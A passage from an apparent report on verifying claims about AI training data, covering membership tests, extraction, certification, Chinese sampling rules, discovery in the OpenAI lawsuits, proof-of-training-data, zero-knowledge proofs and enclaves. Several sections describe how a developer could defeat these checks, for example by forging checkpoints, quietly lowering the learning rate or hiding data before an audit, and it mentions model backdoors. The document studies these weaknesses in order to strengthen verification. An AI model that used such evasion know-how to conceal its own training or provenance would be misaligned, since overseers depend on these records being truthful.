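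Pratyush Maini and others, who developed dataset inference, suggested comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft. They also point out that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne". A test that swapped the names would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

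Banaei and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute this argument. They could measure their false-positive rate because they flipped the coins before training and had a reference run from the model's maker. A novelist whose book is already on sale can no longer do that. A checker inside the company might be able to train a suitable reference model, but anyone with enough access to do so could search the training data for the book instead.

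### Markers planted before publication

An author can avoid the problem by preparing before publishing. The author makes a list of 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in their web pages, for example in code that browsers don't display. The other 999 stay unpublished. Once a new model comes out, a checker ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on each.

If the marker was not in the training data, nothing distinguishes it from the other 999, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. This probability, 0.001, is the *p-value* for ranking first. In general, if the checker counts any place in the top *k* out of *N* candidates as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. Because this bound comes from the author's random draw, it holds however the developer trained the model and whatever else was in the data, and nobody has to retrain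 the model to calculate it.

The draw has to be honest, so a third party would want proof that the author fixed the list and the choice before testing the model. The marker must also be meaningless, so it doesn't influence what other people write. Even then, if 1,000 authors ran the test on a model trained on none of their pages, about one would see their marker rank first by luck.

Getting a detectable trace at all is the harder problem. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a method that requires an author to mark multiple documents. Instead of planting markers, the researchers tested BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes, which are random-looking codes that already occur in web text. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the model's training data. Reaching that number is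 feasible for a newspaper or a busy blogger, but much less so for someone with a single short story online. A larger training set weakens the trace, though a larger model can make up for it.

A developer might also remove strings of gibberish while cleaning its data. *Watermarking* hides the signal in the wording instead. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program writes or rewrites the text to favour the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. According to Zhang and colleagues, a test can detect this with few false alarms when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. No single author supplies 5 per cent of a large general-purpose model's training text, but one dataset could easily make up that much of the material for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

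*Leave No TRACE* (2025) tested a watermark of this kind on fine-tuned models. It reports strong detections across all its datasets and no significant result in 12 checks on models trained without the marked data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that steer a document's topics and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. An AUC gives little information about the rate of false accusations. The simple *k*/*N* guarantee applies only if the author chose the marker at random from equally likely alternatives.

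### Getting the text back out

The most persuasive evidence for a judge or journalist that a model was trained on a text is output that reproduces the text. Researchers call this *extraction*, and say a model has *memorised* a text if someone can reconstruct it from the model by any means.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

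A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. This is a strict test because the probability of the whole continuation is the product of 50 separate token probabilities. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would reproduce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. To reach 0.1 per cent, it has to give the correct tokens a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

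By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The researchers got it to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book, starting from only the first few words of the first chapter. An average over many books would have hidden this, and a rights holder needs to know whether a particular model has memorised a particular book.

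Extraction avoids the need for a comparison set only if the output would be very unlikely without training on the text. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence of such training, and neither is repeating a sentence from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a long, distinctive output from a short prompt that has many other plausible continuations. They also want few attempts, since someone who tries millions of prompts may eventually get a match by chance. They estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, so this argument is less rigorous than the one for random markers.

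A model can also complete text that it did not train on by piecing it together from fragments, as in the experiments by Liu and others mentioned earlier. A single recited paragraph is therefore weaker evidence of training than it looks, particularly if the web contains many quotations, paraphrases or near-copies of it. It is much harder to explain the recitation of a whole novel this way.

Even if a model reproduces a complete novel, this supports only the claim that the novel's text was in the training data. It doesn't support a claim about the source, such as "they took it from Books3", because many websites might each have posted a chapter. Shen and colleagues also note that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

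### When a search finds nothing

An outside test can confirm that a text was in the training data if the text contains a marker that its author chose at random, or if it is long and distinctive and the model reproduces it. A test can sometimes confirm that a collection was included, if the checker has a good reference model and comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data. For an ordinary document that the developer used once, the test will usually be inconclusive.

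A checker learns very little from a negative result. The basic test with the near-ideal reference flags 3.8 per cent of members and 1 per cent of non-members. A novelist who thought it 50 per cent likely that the developer used their story should lower that only to about 49 per cent after a negative result. More powerful tests would lower it further, but Banaei and colleagues warn against taking their own negative results as a sign that no evidence of membership exists.

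Failure to extract a passage from a model doesn't show that the passage was absent from the training data either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of one of their models, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713 in practice. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting it once. A developer that answers a copyright complaint by showing that its chatbot doesn't reproduce the book has shown only that the book is hard to extract.

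A completeness claim such as "we used no customer data" is even harder to verify from outside, because even a test that almost never missed a record used in training would cover only the records a checker knew to try. Ruling data out requires evidence about the training run itself, which *proof-of-training-data* methods are meant to provide.

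## Inspecting the data: licence certificates and sampling rules

A checker who can read a developer's contracts or training files can examine claims that tests on the finished model can't settle, such as whether the developer paid for its data. But the contracts and files come from the developer. How much a reader can rely on the result depends partly on whether anyone can force the developer to hand over more, and on what happens if it lies.

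### A certificate for licensed data

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit led by the composer and technologist Ed Newton-Rex, certifies generative AI companies that get rights holders' consent for their training data. Developers that rely on *fair use*, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, don't qualify.

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be supplied for training under a contract with someone who has the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or fully owned by the developer. The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on and any model that generated its synthetic data. Otherwise, a developer could train on the output of a model that had learned from pirated songs. The developer also needs "a robust process" for checking its suppliers' rights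 and for recording which data went into each training run.

To apply for Fairly Trained's certificate, a company fills in a short online form, then sends a written submission with a fee of $150 to $500. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. If certified, the company pays $500 to $6,000 a year, depending on its revenue, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate annually. The published procedure doesn't mention opening the training files or testing the model.

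A reviewer working this way can check an origin claim by judging whether the sources an applicant describes meet the rules. But a claim about "all of the training data" is also a completeness claim, and the reviewer has to trust the applicant to have disclosed every source. Fairly Trained also accepts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent, so a certified model could have been trained on a musician's recordings without anyone having asked the musician.

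An undated list on Fairly Trained's website names 13 certified companies and models. Eleven make music or other sound, one (Voicemod) changes people's voices, and one (KL3M) is a language model for businesses. The list includes no developer of a leading chatbot. The image-generation company Bria is also missing, although Publishers Weekly's *New nonprofit launches to certify copyright friendly AI practices* (2024) named it among the first nine certified companies. The list gives no reason, so a buyer can't tell whether Bria's certificate lapsed or Fairly Trained withdrew it.

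A certificate may also cover only part of a product. An image generator, for example, can combine three models, each trained on different data. According to Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, a company can have a single model certified but must tell users which parts of the system are uncertified. The music platform Jen and the audio company Kits AI were the first to receive the new badge for individual models. Neither is on the list of 13, which may predate their certification.

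In *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*, Fairly Trained says it expects companies to report changes that would make them ineligible for the certificate. It can withdraw a certificate without a refund if new information comes to light, but it mentions no other penalty for an incorrect submission. New information would probably have to come from someone who knows the data, and Shen and colleagues suggest that consumers, data workers or vendors may have to report problems. A certifier that sees only what an applicant submits can easily miss undisclosed material, as happened with breast implants.

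### China's 4,000-item sample

Chinese rules call for someone to inspect the training data itself. Providers that file a generative AI service with the authorities submit a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, explains how to carry it out. It requires people to check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software must also check at least 10 per cent of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98 per cent. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

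A national standard with the same title, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect as GB/T 45654-2025 on 1 November 2025. It keeps both pass rates but applies the sample sizes to each type of data, so a service trained on text and images needs at least 8,000 hand-checked items. The standard gives these methods in an appendix "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

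Under the 2024 document, a provider can assess itself or hire a third-party agency. A self-assessment needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part, although the legal representative may also sign in one of the other roles. Even with these signatures, it is a first-party declaration in ISO/IEC's terms. The 2025 standard is written for providers, but regulators and third-party evaluators can also use it as a reference.

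Under the 2025 standard, assessors also sample the paperwork behind the data. They check the licences of at least 10 per cent of the open-source datasets and the contracts for at least 10 per cent of commercial purchases. For data the provider collected itself, they look for collection records on at least 1,000 items, then check 100 of those items for material whose owners had prohibited its collection. A single failure in that sample makes the result non-compliant. This tests a claim about the data's origin more directly than Fairly Trained's published procedure does, because the assessor chooses which records to examine.

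### How much a sample can reveal

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate a common problem well. The hand check allows 160 failures. If 5 per cent of the whole collection were bad, the sample would contain about 200 bad items, and the collection would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing. At exactly 4 per cent, it would have about an even chance, and at 3 per cent it would almost certainly pass. These figures hardly depend on whether the collection has a million items or a billion.

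The permitted number of bad items does grow with the size of the collection. In a collection of a billion items, a 4 per cent failure rate means 40 million bad ones. A provider could pass the hand check with tens of millions of pirated articles or private messages in its training data, if the software check also missed enough of them.

Rare items need a different calculation. If a share *p* of the collection is bad, a random item is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random items are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad item, a checker needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

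*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small shares, the answer is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

| Share of items that are bad | Bad items in a billion | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 million | 74 |
| 1% | 10 million | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | about 3 million |

By the same formula, if all 4,000 items in a sample are fine, the checker can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 0.075 per cent of the collection is bad. A collection of a billion items could still include almost 750,000 bad ones. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing one particular file, such as a customer's selfie, the checker would have to examine 95 per cent of the collection.

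This assumes that the checker recognises a bad item on sight. If they overlook one in five, the sample needed when 1 per cent of items are bad rises from 299 to 373. Sometimes they can't recognise a bad item, since a pirated photograph looks the same as a licensed one. Software can examine far more items than people can, but a filter that doesn't recognise a type of violation will miss it every time.

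A larger sample cannot reveal data that the checker never receives. Suppose a developer trained on a billion items, including 5 million pirated books, and moved the books to another server before the assessment. Neither a sample of 4,000 nor a complete search of the remaining 995 million items would find any of them. The statistics describe only the collection the checker sampled, so the checker needs separate evidence that this collection is everything the developer used for training.

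### OpenAI's training data in court

Authors and news publishers who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement have been able to inspect some of the company's non-public data. In 2024 lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors agreed terms for viewing it at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view the data. A judge adopted an inspection protocol with a secure room and a computer without internet access, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

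The detailed terms for Microsoft, a defendant in the publishers' suits, are public. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lets the publishers' lawyers and experts search data used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models. They must give five days' notice, show photo identification, sign a log and leave their phones outside. They can install their own search software if Microsoft approves it and, with notice, run searches overnight. They may note file names and match counts but not copy the text. To get a printed extract for a court filing, they save it in a special folder, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object. Only people cleared for "attorneys' eyes only" material may see the data.

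The authors gained access to more data after a dispute over how much OpenAI had to produce. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), an account by the law firm Debevoise, reports that OpenAI had already handed over the datasets LibGen 1 and 2, which the authors said contained pirated copies of their books. The authors also wanted all of "English Colang", a dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only its documents of 20,000 words or more, which would have left out most short stories and any book stored as separate chapters. In January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset, while keeping its size and technical details secret.

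The publishers had more trouble searching OpenAI's training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did not "currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently, so the judge ordered a "sandbox" where the publishers could search them. OpenAI provided two virtual machines. From the start of November, the legal teams spent more than 150 hours searching before OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one machine, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024). The company recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the lawyers couldn't use them to trace where the publishers' articles appeared.

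OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says that the *Times* had asked for the change that caused the loss and had wrongly stored its searches on a temporary drive. It also says that no actual data disappeared and that the *Times* only had to run the searches again. In both accounts, the checkers were working on machines that OpenAI controlled.

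The publishers made a more serious allegation in July 2026. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their work when it told the court that it could not do so efficiently. The publishers say they learned this only when an OpenAI representative testified a second time. Law360 reported in April 2026 that the judge had ordered the second session after finding the witness unprepared for the first. The motion presents only the publishers' side, and its public version redacts the key testimony.

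By September 2026 the publishers had counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI had counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both counts could be right, because the publishers were counting inputs and OpenAI was counting outputs. The publishers also dispute the sample of 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, and replaced millions of those they had asked for. If so, the sample's large size doesn't make the estimate reliable, because a larger sample would still miss the conversations that were removed. OpenAI says it resisted handing over conversations to protect users' privacy.

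### What a court can force

Fairly Trained can refuse to certify a company that won't answer its questions, but it can't make the company answer. A developer with pirated books in its training data has little reason to apply. The judges in the OpenAI cases, by contrast, rejected a partial dataset and sent a witness back to testify. They also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs and parts of its president's journal, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In court, the company's opponents search the data and have a strong incentive to find gaps, and a company that misleads the court risks sanctions much more serious than losing a $6,000 certificate.

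But litigation is a slow and expensive way to get this information. The *Times* sued in December 2023, and the publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before they requested sanctions. Their lawyers search for their own clients' articles, so a novelist who isn't part of the suits learns little about their own book. Much of the evidence stays secret even when it appears in a filing. A Fairly Trained certificate is public, costs far less, and makes a claim about all of a model's training data, although the checking behind it is much weaker.

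Courts also limit what they make companies produce. In the authors' case against Meta, the judge ordered the company to produce more of its fine-tuning datasets but thought that requiring the raw data would be too burdensome because of their size. A court order also can't restore files that a company has destroyed. The authors suing OpenAI accuse it of destroying data related to books. Law360 reported that in February 2026 a judge set aside an order requiring OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications about deleted training datasets.

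## Proving what a model was trained on: logs, re-runs and cryptography

A checker who searches a developer's files can't tell from the files alone whether the developer trained on anything else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed comparing the files with a record of the training run. The paper uses the term *proof-of-training-data* for any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker that training on a given dataset produced a given set of weights. A procedure that worked perfectly would confirm a developer's claim that the files contain all the training data.

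Under the 2023 protocol, a verifier repeats only parts of the training run and checks the rest with tests that need less computing power. A government that routinely repeated whole runs would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Even a full repeat wouldn't reproduce the results exactly, because hardware carries out the arithmetic with small variations.

### The 2023 protocol, step by step

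The protocol extends *proof-of-learning*, which Hengrui Jia and others introduced in 2021 to help settle who owns a model. The owner hands over *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training, and a checker repeats the training between a few of them. This is meant to show that the owner trained the model, not to identify the data they used. Other researchers soon found ways to cheat, such as making up data that appears to produce one checkpoint from the previous one.

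Choi and colleagues' version has six steps:

1. The developer computes a *hash* of each training item, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the item. It combines the hashes with a random number to get a *seed*.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment of the data.
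4. The developer gives the checker the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The checker recomputes the seed, then confirms that the starting weights and data order follow from it and that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
6. The checker runs cheap tests on every segment and repeats the training for any that look suspicious. A repeated segment must end close to the reported checkpoint.

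Without the seed, a developer that wanted to hide its real data could choose starting weights close to the finished model, or craft training items that push the weights towards it. The seed makes the data order change completely if even one character in one item changes, so the developer would have to try false datasets one after another to find one that fits the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues argue that this is impractical, but don't claim that the whole protocol is provably secure.

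The main low-compute test relies on memorisation. The researchers measure how much a model has memorised an item as its average loss on text held out of training, minus its loss on the item. On average, this score peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item, and then fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint, the peak will be missing. Membership inference on a finished model can use only the memorisation that remains at the end of training, whereas this test can use checkpoints saved soon after the model trained on the item.

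The checker can also use the scores to estimate the largest share of the claimed data that the developer could have skipped. Suppose the checker measures how much each held-out text's score rose during a segment, and finds the level below which 10 per cent of these increases fall. Skipped items should behave like held-out texts, so about 10 per cent of the skipped items should fall below that level too. If only 2 per cent of all the segment's items do, the developer can have skipped at most about 20 per cent of the segment's items (0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2).

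### What the tests caught and missed

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 segments. The researchers also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that the memorisation peak was clearer in larger models. They used GPT-2 to simulate four ways of cheating.

| Way of cheating | What the researchers tried | Result |
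|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched to a different training run after the ninth checkpoint | Caught. The weights jumped abruptly, and the later checkpoints had no trace of the earlier data. |
| Inventing checkpoints | Filled the gap between a real checkpoint and the final one with weighted averages | Caught. The model's loss on held-out text looked normal, but the memorisation peaks were missing. |
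| Skipping data | Left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | Flagged. The checker has to re-run the segment to confirm it. |
| Adding data | Added 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent more data in the form of GitHub code, to one segment | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved suspiciously far. A re-run can confirm it. |

If the checker samples 1 per cent of the data, the new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. Re-running just one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6 per cent. If a developer had falsified one segment, a checker who re-ran two at random would have only a 1 in 9 chance of picking it, so the checker needs the tests to decide which segments to re-run.

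Both kinds of test can miss small additions to the training data. The checker can't measure memorisation of a text they don't have, and a modest amount of extra data in a few segments may not change the weights noticeably. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or 0.03 per cent of a GPT-2 segment. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5 per cent, or nearly 190 such novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or *backdoors*, which make a model misbehave in response to a secret cue. They also expect a checker to miss the omission of a few items. A developer might hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which shrinks the changes to the weights.

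The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can hash the data before training starts. This gap has grown since 2023 because developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The developer must also trust the checker with its data, code and weights.

### Recording every update

Several newer systems make it harder to falsify the record of a training run afterwards. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model posts a combined hash of the checkpoints to a shared ledger at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier then picks segments to re-run, using a random number that didn't exist when the hash was posted, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer therefore can't know in advance which segments will be checked, and can delete the checkpoints for the other segments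 after the draw to save storage.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log every update to a model's weights. Each log entry contains a hash of the data used for that update and fingerprints of the model's state before and after. The entries form a chain, so altering one breaks the links that follow. The software also replays about 1 per cent of updates, chosen at random. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected added data much more reliably than Choi and colleagues' method. It lengthened training of the 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 per cent.

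Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when someone adds enough data to corrupt a model, but a single false update has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being replayed. It would take 299 false updates to give a 95 per cent chance of replaying at least one. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, one update covered about 490,000 tokens, enough for more than three novels.

The log also depends on a sealed program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. This is a strong assumption, because the developer has full control of those machines and a motive to cheat.

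The replays are still necessary when the entries are chained. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a chained training ledger whose checks can show that the record is intact, but not that the developer trained the model correctly. If the developer writes a false entry during training, the chain will preserve it.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer first publishes *commitments* to its dataset and weights. Like a hash, a commitment prevents the developer from later substituting different data or weights, but doesn't disclose the originals. The developer then expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all.

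Much of training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a sum. In a procedure called *sumcheck*, the verifier checks such a sum by asking the developer random questions. Each question halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 questions. The verifier will almost certainly catch a developer that cheats.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify a completeness claim confidentially. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first proves that a committed dataset produced the committed weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the committed data and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. To check a claim that no customer data was used, the auditor could ask how many training items match a list of customers' files.

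Zero-knowledge proofs of training are quick to check but extremely slow to produce. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved training steps for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step on a single training example took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. Creating the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than 4 seconds.

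*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (November 2026), lists no proof of training for a larger model, and puts the time to prove a training step at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. Proving is slow partly because AI chips work with rounded 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic, often on 256-bit numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate result, which takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. This fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

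Liao and colleagues' proofs cover only *LoRA* fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. A company could use them to prove that it fine-tuned a model on licensed articles, even if the original model had been trained on pirated books.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove how a finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how the model scores on it. Proving the main operations in a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. The method could confirm a claim about behaviour, such as that a model performs similarly on text about two groups, without exposing the weights. Despite the "proof of training" in its name, it doesn't show which data the developer used.

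*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that much larger proofs are feasible. It cites an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In the design it proposes, the developer would hash intermediate results during training, and an auditor's devices would record traffic between the machines. The developer would then need to prove only the calculations the auditor picks at random. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the paper estimates this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training costs.

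Nobody has built this system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving *backpropagation*, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. They have yet to demonstrate this on even a million parameters. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their network for each token, as many of the largest do. The strictest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels depend on tools of this kind.

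### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware is much faster. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A checker elsewhere can compare this hash with that of a program they have reviewed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that extend this protection across several GPUs and the connections between them.

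A hardware attestation identifies the software loaded at launch. It may also give evidence about training data, depending on what that software does. For example, an approved program could hash every file it reads and sign the list of hashes together with a hash of the finished weights. To hide data, a developer would then have to get it past the program, or train the model further elsewhere and present the result as the attested model. A checker can detect the further training by comparing a hash of the released weights with the signed one.

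The checker has to trust the chip manufacturer and the enclave's design, but researchers have broken into earlier enclaves, for instance by inferring secrets from a chip's activity. Many organisations also have older equipment. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the most widely available enclaves run on ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical. The paper proposes sending the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU and having the enclave recheck a random selection of them.

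In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, piloted an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to protect the model. OpenMined's PySyft software let a researcher write the test using made-up stand-ins for the model and questions. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the code, and sent the real model and questions, encrypted, to an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Only the researcher received the results.

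The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and writing and approving the code took the rest. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing real secrets.

A later test did involve real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

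Both tests examined behaviour, and neither was designed to show what data the models were trained on. The research group EleutherAI came closer by working with OpenMined to let an outsider examine a non-public training dataset through PySyft. PySyft protects the data during the examination, but a checker would still need a training record to show that a particular model was trained on that dataset.

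### Signed records and their fields

A developer can also simply sign a machine-readable statement about its data or model. This costs very little, and three existing formats are suitable.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its credentials mainly for photographs, video and other media, but they can also describe datasets. Software developers use in-toto records to document how they built a program, and the same format can document a training run. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a tool for model signing, which covers the files that make up a finished model.

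| Record | Main fields | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA credential | Hash of the file, software that wrote the record, actions such as creating or editing, earlier files used as "ingredients", signer's certificate | The file matches the one the signer described. |
| in-toto build record | Names and hashes of the outputs, type of statement, and details that can include the code, input datasets, settings and the service that ran the job | The signer vouches that these inputs produced these outputs. |
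| Model signature | Names and hashes of the model's files, signer's identity | The files are the ones the signer approved. |

In each case, the signature is reliable only if the signer alone controls the key, because anyone who steals it can sign too. A valid signature also doesn't make the statement true. If a developer trains on a licensed archive and a folder of pirated books, then signs an in-toto record that lists only the archive, the signature will be valid and every hash will match. In ISO/IEC's terms, the record is a first-party declaration, like the summaries that California requires.

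With the record, a customer can still detect if someone has swapped the model's files, and the developer can't quietly change its account of the training data after a lawsuit begins. The record is stronger evidence if the signer is an independent cloud company that ran the training job, or secure hardware running a program that the checker has reviewed. Missing records are harder to interpret. A photographer may attach a C2PA credential that forbids AI training, but a website or scraper can strip it from the image, so the developer may never see it.

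### A perfect record of pirated books

All these methods can at best connect a model's weights to a particular dataset. They can't show whether the data was pirated, because a pirated novel can be hashed and used in a zero-knowledge proof just as a purchased one can. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proves claims about a model relative to a committed dataset, but explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider chooses or forges that dataset.

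*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a method in which the developer commits to a list of data sources and rules about which items are eligible, then proves that every batch followed the rules. The proof doesn't show that the labels on the data are correct, so a pirated scan that a supplier has labelled "licensed" would still pass a rule that allows only licensed items.

Before committing to its training data, a developer can also replace pirated novels with paraphrases written by a model trained on them. Fairly Trained's rules forbid this. An accurate log of the new model's training would list only the paraphrases, and searching it for a sentence from one of the novels would probably find nothing. To rule this out, a checker would need a similar record for the model that wrote the paraphrases, and for any model that supplied that model's training data.

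A checker still needs the contracts and payment records to verify a claim about where data came from. A training record can then help establish whether the files the developer used are the ones covered by the contract, but only if the contract or delivery record identifies those files precisely, for example by listing their hashes.

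## Bias and accuracy claims: a face-recognition vendor and New York's hiring audits

Running an AI system, or counting the decisions it has already made, can be enough to check a claim about how it behaves. US regulators have acted against two companies over such claims, one about bias in face recognition and one about errors in medical notes. New York City requires employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats different groups.

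### "Zero gender or racial bias"

The California company IntelliVision sells face-recognition software for products such as home security systems, which owners unlock by scanning their face. Between late 2018 and early 2024, its website advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". It also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, accused IntelliVision of making false or unsupported claims.

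According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, then used technology to create variants of those images. Twenty variants per person would make 2 million images, so IntelliVision's separate statement that it trained on "millions of images" might have been true. The FTC's charge concerned the claim about millions of faces.

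For accuracy and bias, the FTC could point to public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST tests vendors' face-recognition algorithms and publishes error rates for different groups. It has found that many algorithms wrongly match East Asian, American Indian, and West and East African faces more often than Eastern European ones, and women's faces more often than men's.

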